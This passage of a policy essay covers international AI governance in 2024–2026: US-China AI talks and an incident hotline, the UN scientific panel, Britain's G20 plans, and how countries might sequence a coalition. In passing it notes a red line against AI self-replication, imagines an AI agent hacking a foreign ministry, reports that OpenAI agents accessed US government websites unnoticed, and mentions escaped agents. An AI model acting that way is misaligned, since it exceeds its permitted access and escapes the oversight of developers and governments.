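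Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 several of them, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Amodei's speed limit addresses a similar danger, so some influential people in China would understand the case for such a limit.

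In November 2026, Xi told Pacific leaders that they were "like passengers riding the same boat", as Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*. At the same meeting, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Xi also told Trump that their countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account edited by Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*.

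These statements are weak evidence of what Beijing would do. A country that is behind has an interest in asking the leader to share and slow down, and a government planning sabotage would not announce it. Beijing's actions are better evidence. It has spent heavily on its own chip industry, and in 2025 it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs, which showed that it was willing to use its hold over supply chains.

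So far, China has responded to pressure mostly by reducing its dependence and retaliating in trade. That fits a mild form of the theory, in which a state that fears falling behind acts early to protect itself. The more dangerous form is untested, because the American lead in models has not kept growing. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's September warning about AI seriously but argues that nobody should use it as an excuse to escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

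### The September summit and its hotline

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed for much of the next two years.

They resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Negotiators left chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This made agreement easier but excluded the subject on which the two sides have the most to offer each other.

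Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' AI announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. But it quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the new working-level contacts as an effort to make relations more durable.

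Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

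The hotline could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American AI agent hacked a Chinese ministry, it would look like American espionage, and a quick explanation might stop China from retaliating. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had made public who would answer the line, what counted as an incident or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

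There are also two practical problems. The other side may not answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon. And a government can report only what it knows. Görgen writes that OpenAI did not notice when its agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Outside researchers found the intrusions.

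The contest over chips has continued despite progress on the hotline. Washington announced its latest restrictions three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the restrictions would test the improvement in relations. A coalition that wants both a tighter embargo and Chinese cooperation on safety will have to manage this conflict constantly.

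### The United Nations and the G20

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess evidence, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The panel cannot inspect companies or make rules. It presented its first assessment in July 2026 at the first Dialogue, in Geneva, which 170 countries attended.

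Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the Dialogue's work on safety. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they write that they found scientists and diplomats working separately, and they want the panel's evidence to feed formally into the Dialogue before next May. They also propose a common baseline for safety, built from existing documents such as the G7 code and the Seoul commitments. A trust fund would pay for poorer countries to attend, and small groups of countries would try out rules together and share the results.

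The fund would help with the problem Ryan describes, because a seat is of little use to a government that cannot afford to send an expert. But a common baseline built from voluntary codes would also be voluntary unless governments wrote it into law. So far, the UN route has given many countries a voice but no control over the companies.

China has tried to become the leading sponsor of this wider approach. More than 140 countries co-sponsored its 2024 UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The next year it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. These proposals offer poorer countries participation and technology, which a closed coalition would not. They include much less on limiting frontier models, and an organisation based in China would give Beijing influence over the agenda.

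Britain is seeking a global AI deal through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and Brazil. Britain will hold the presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered it as an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. His proposed Manchester Compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

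Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) supports using the presidency to agree on guardrails against losing control of AI, but warns that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The United States may be harder to persuade. According to Stan (2026), *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, a White House official said in September that the US would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Burnham's compact might survive this opposition if it relied on existing national institutes, but it would then have no independent means of enforcement.

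### Who should go first?

Supporters of these approaches disagree about which countries should belong and in what order they should join. Each order depends on an assumption about how much time is left.

| Sequence | First step | Main strength | What it assumes about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies first | A small group shares chips and agrees on tests, then admits others | Few governments have to agree | Their lead will last until rivals join or accept limits |
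| United States and China first | The two powers agree on alerts, then perhaps on limits | They have about 90 percent of the world's AI compute | They can build enough trust before AI does most AI research |
| Everyone at once | The UN or G20 agrees on common rules | Exposed countries help to write them | Dangerous AI is many years away, or a crisis speeds up the talks |

Starting with democracies speeds up only the first stage of building a coalition. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, took 18 years to admit China. The American lead in AI models is about four to eight months, so a coalition that completed its own rules before approaching Beijing would probably have lost that lead, unless export controls extended it. Starting with democracies works best for the chip supply, where the advantage should last beyond 2030.

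A deal between Washington and Beijing would cover most frontier developers and need only two signatures. It is also the only approach the Trump administration is actively pursuing with China, since it opposes new global bodies. But the two rivals would have to trust each other more than allies do, and they might agree on terms that suit them both but leave the risks to everyone else. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers besides the UK increasingly see a need to cooperate. By acting together, they might win a say in such a deal before it was finished.

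A global agreement would be the most legitimate and probably the slowest. Chatham House's idea of drafting treaties before a crisis could shorten the last stage of reaching one. Chatham House also hopes that preparation would keep governments and international institutions from being "locked out" of whatever order followed the crisis. But if AI soon does most AI research, a process with one meeting a year will have only a few chances to act.

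Governments can choose a different sequence for each measure. Chip controls need about five governments. A pause longer than the democracies' lead would need China to take part, so talks on verifying one should begin well before anybody wants to pause. Incident alerts require the least trust and would help every country that an escaped agent might reach. Governments could open an alert system to all those countries now, with a staffed contact point in each, so that the next warning does not go to a public mailbox.
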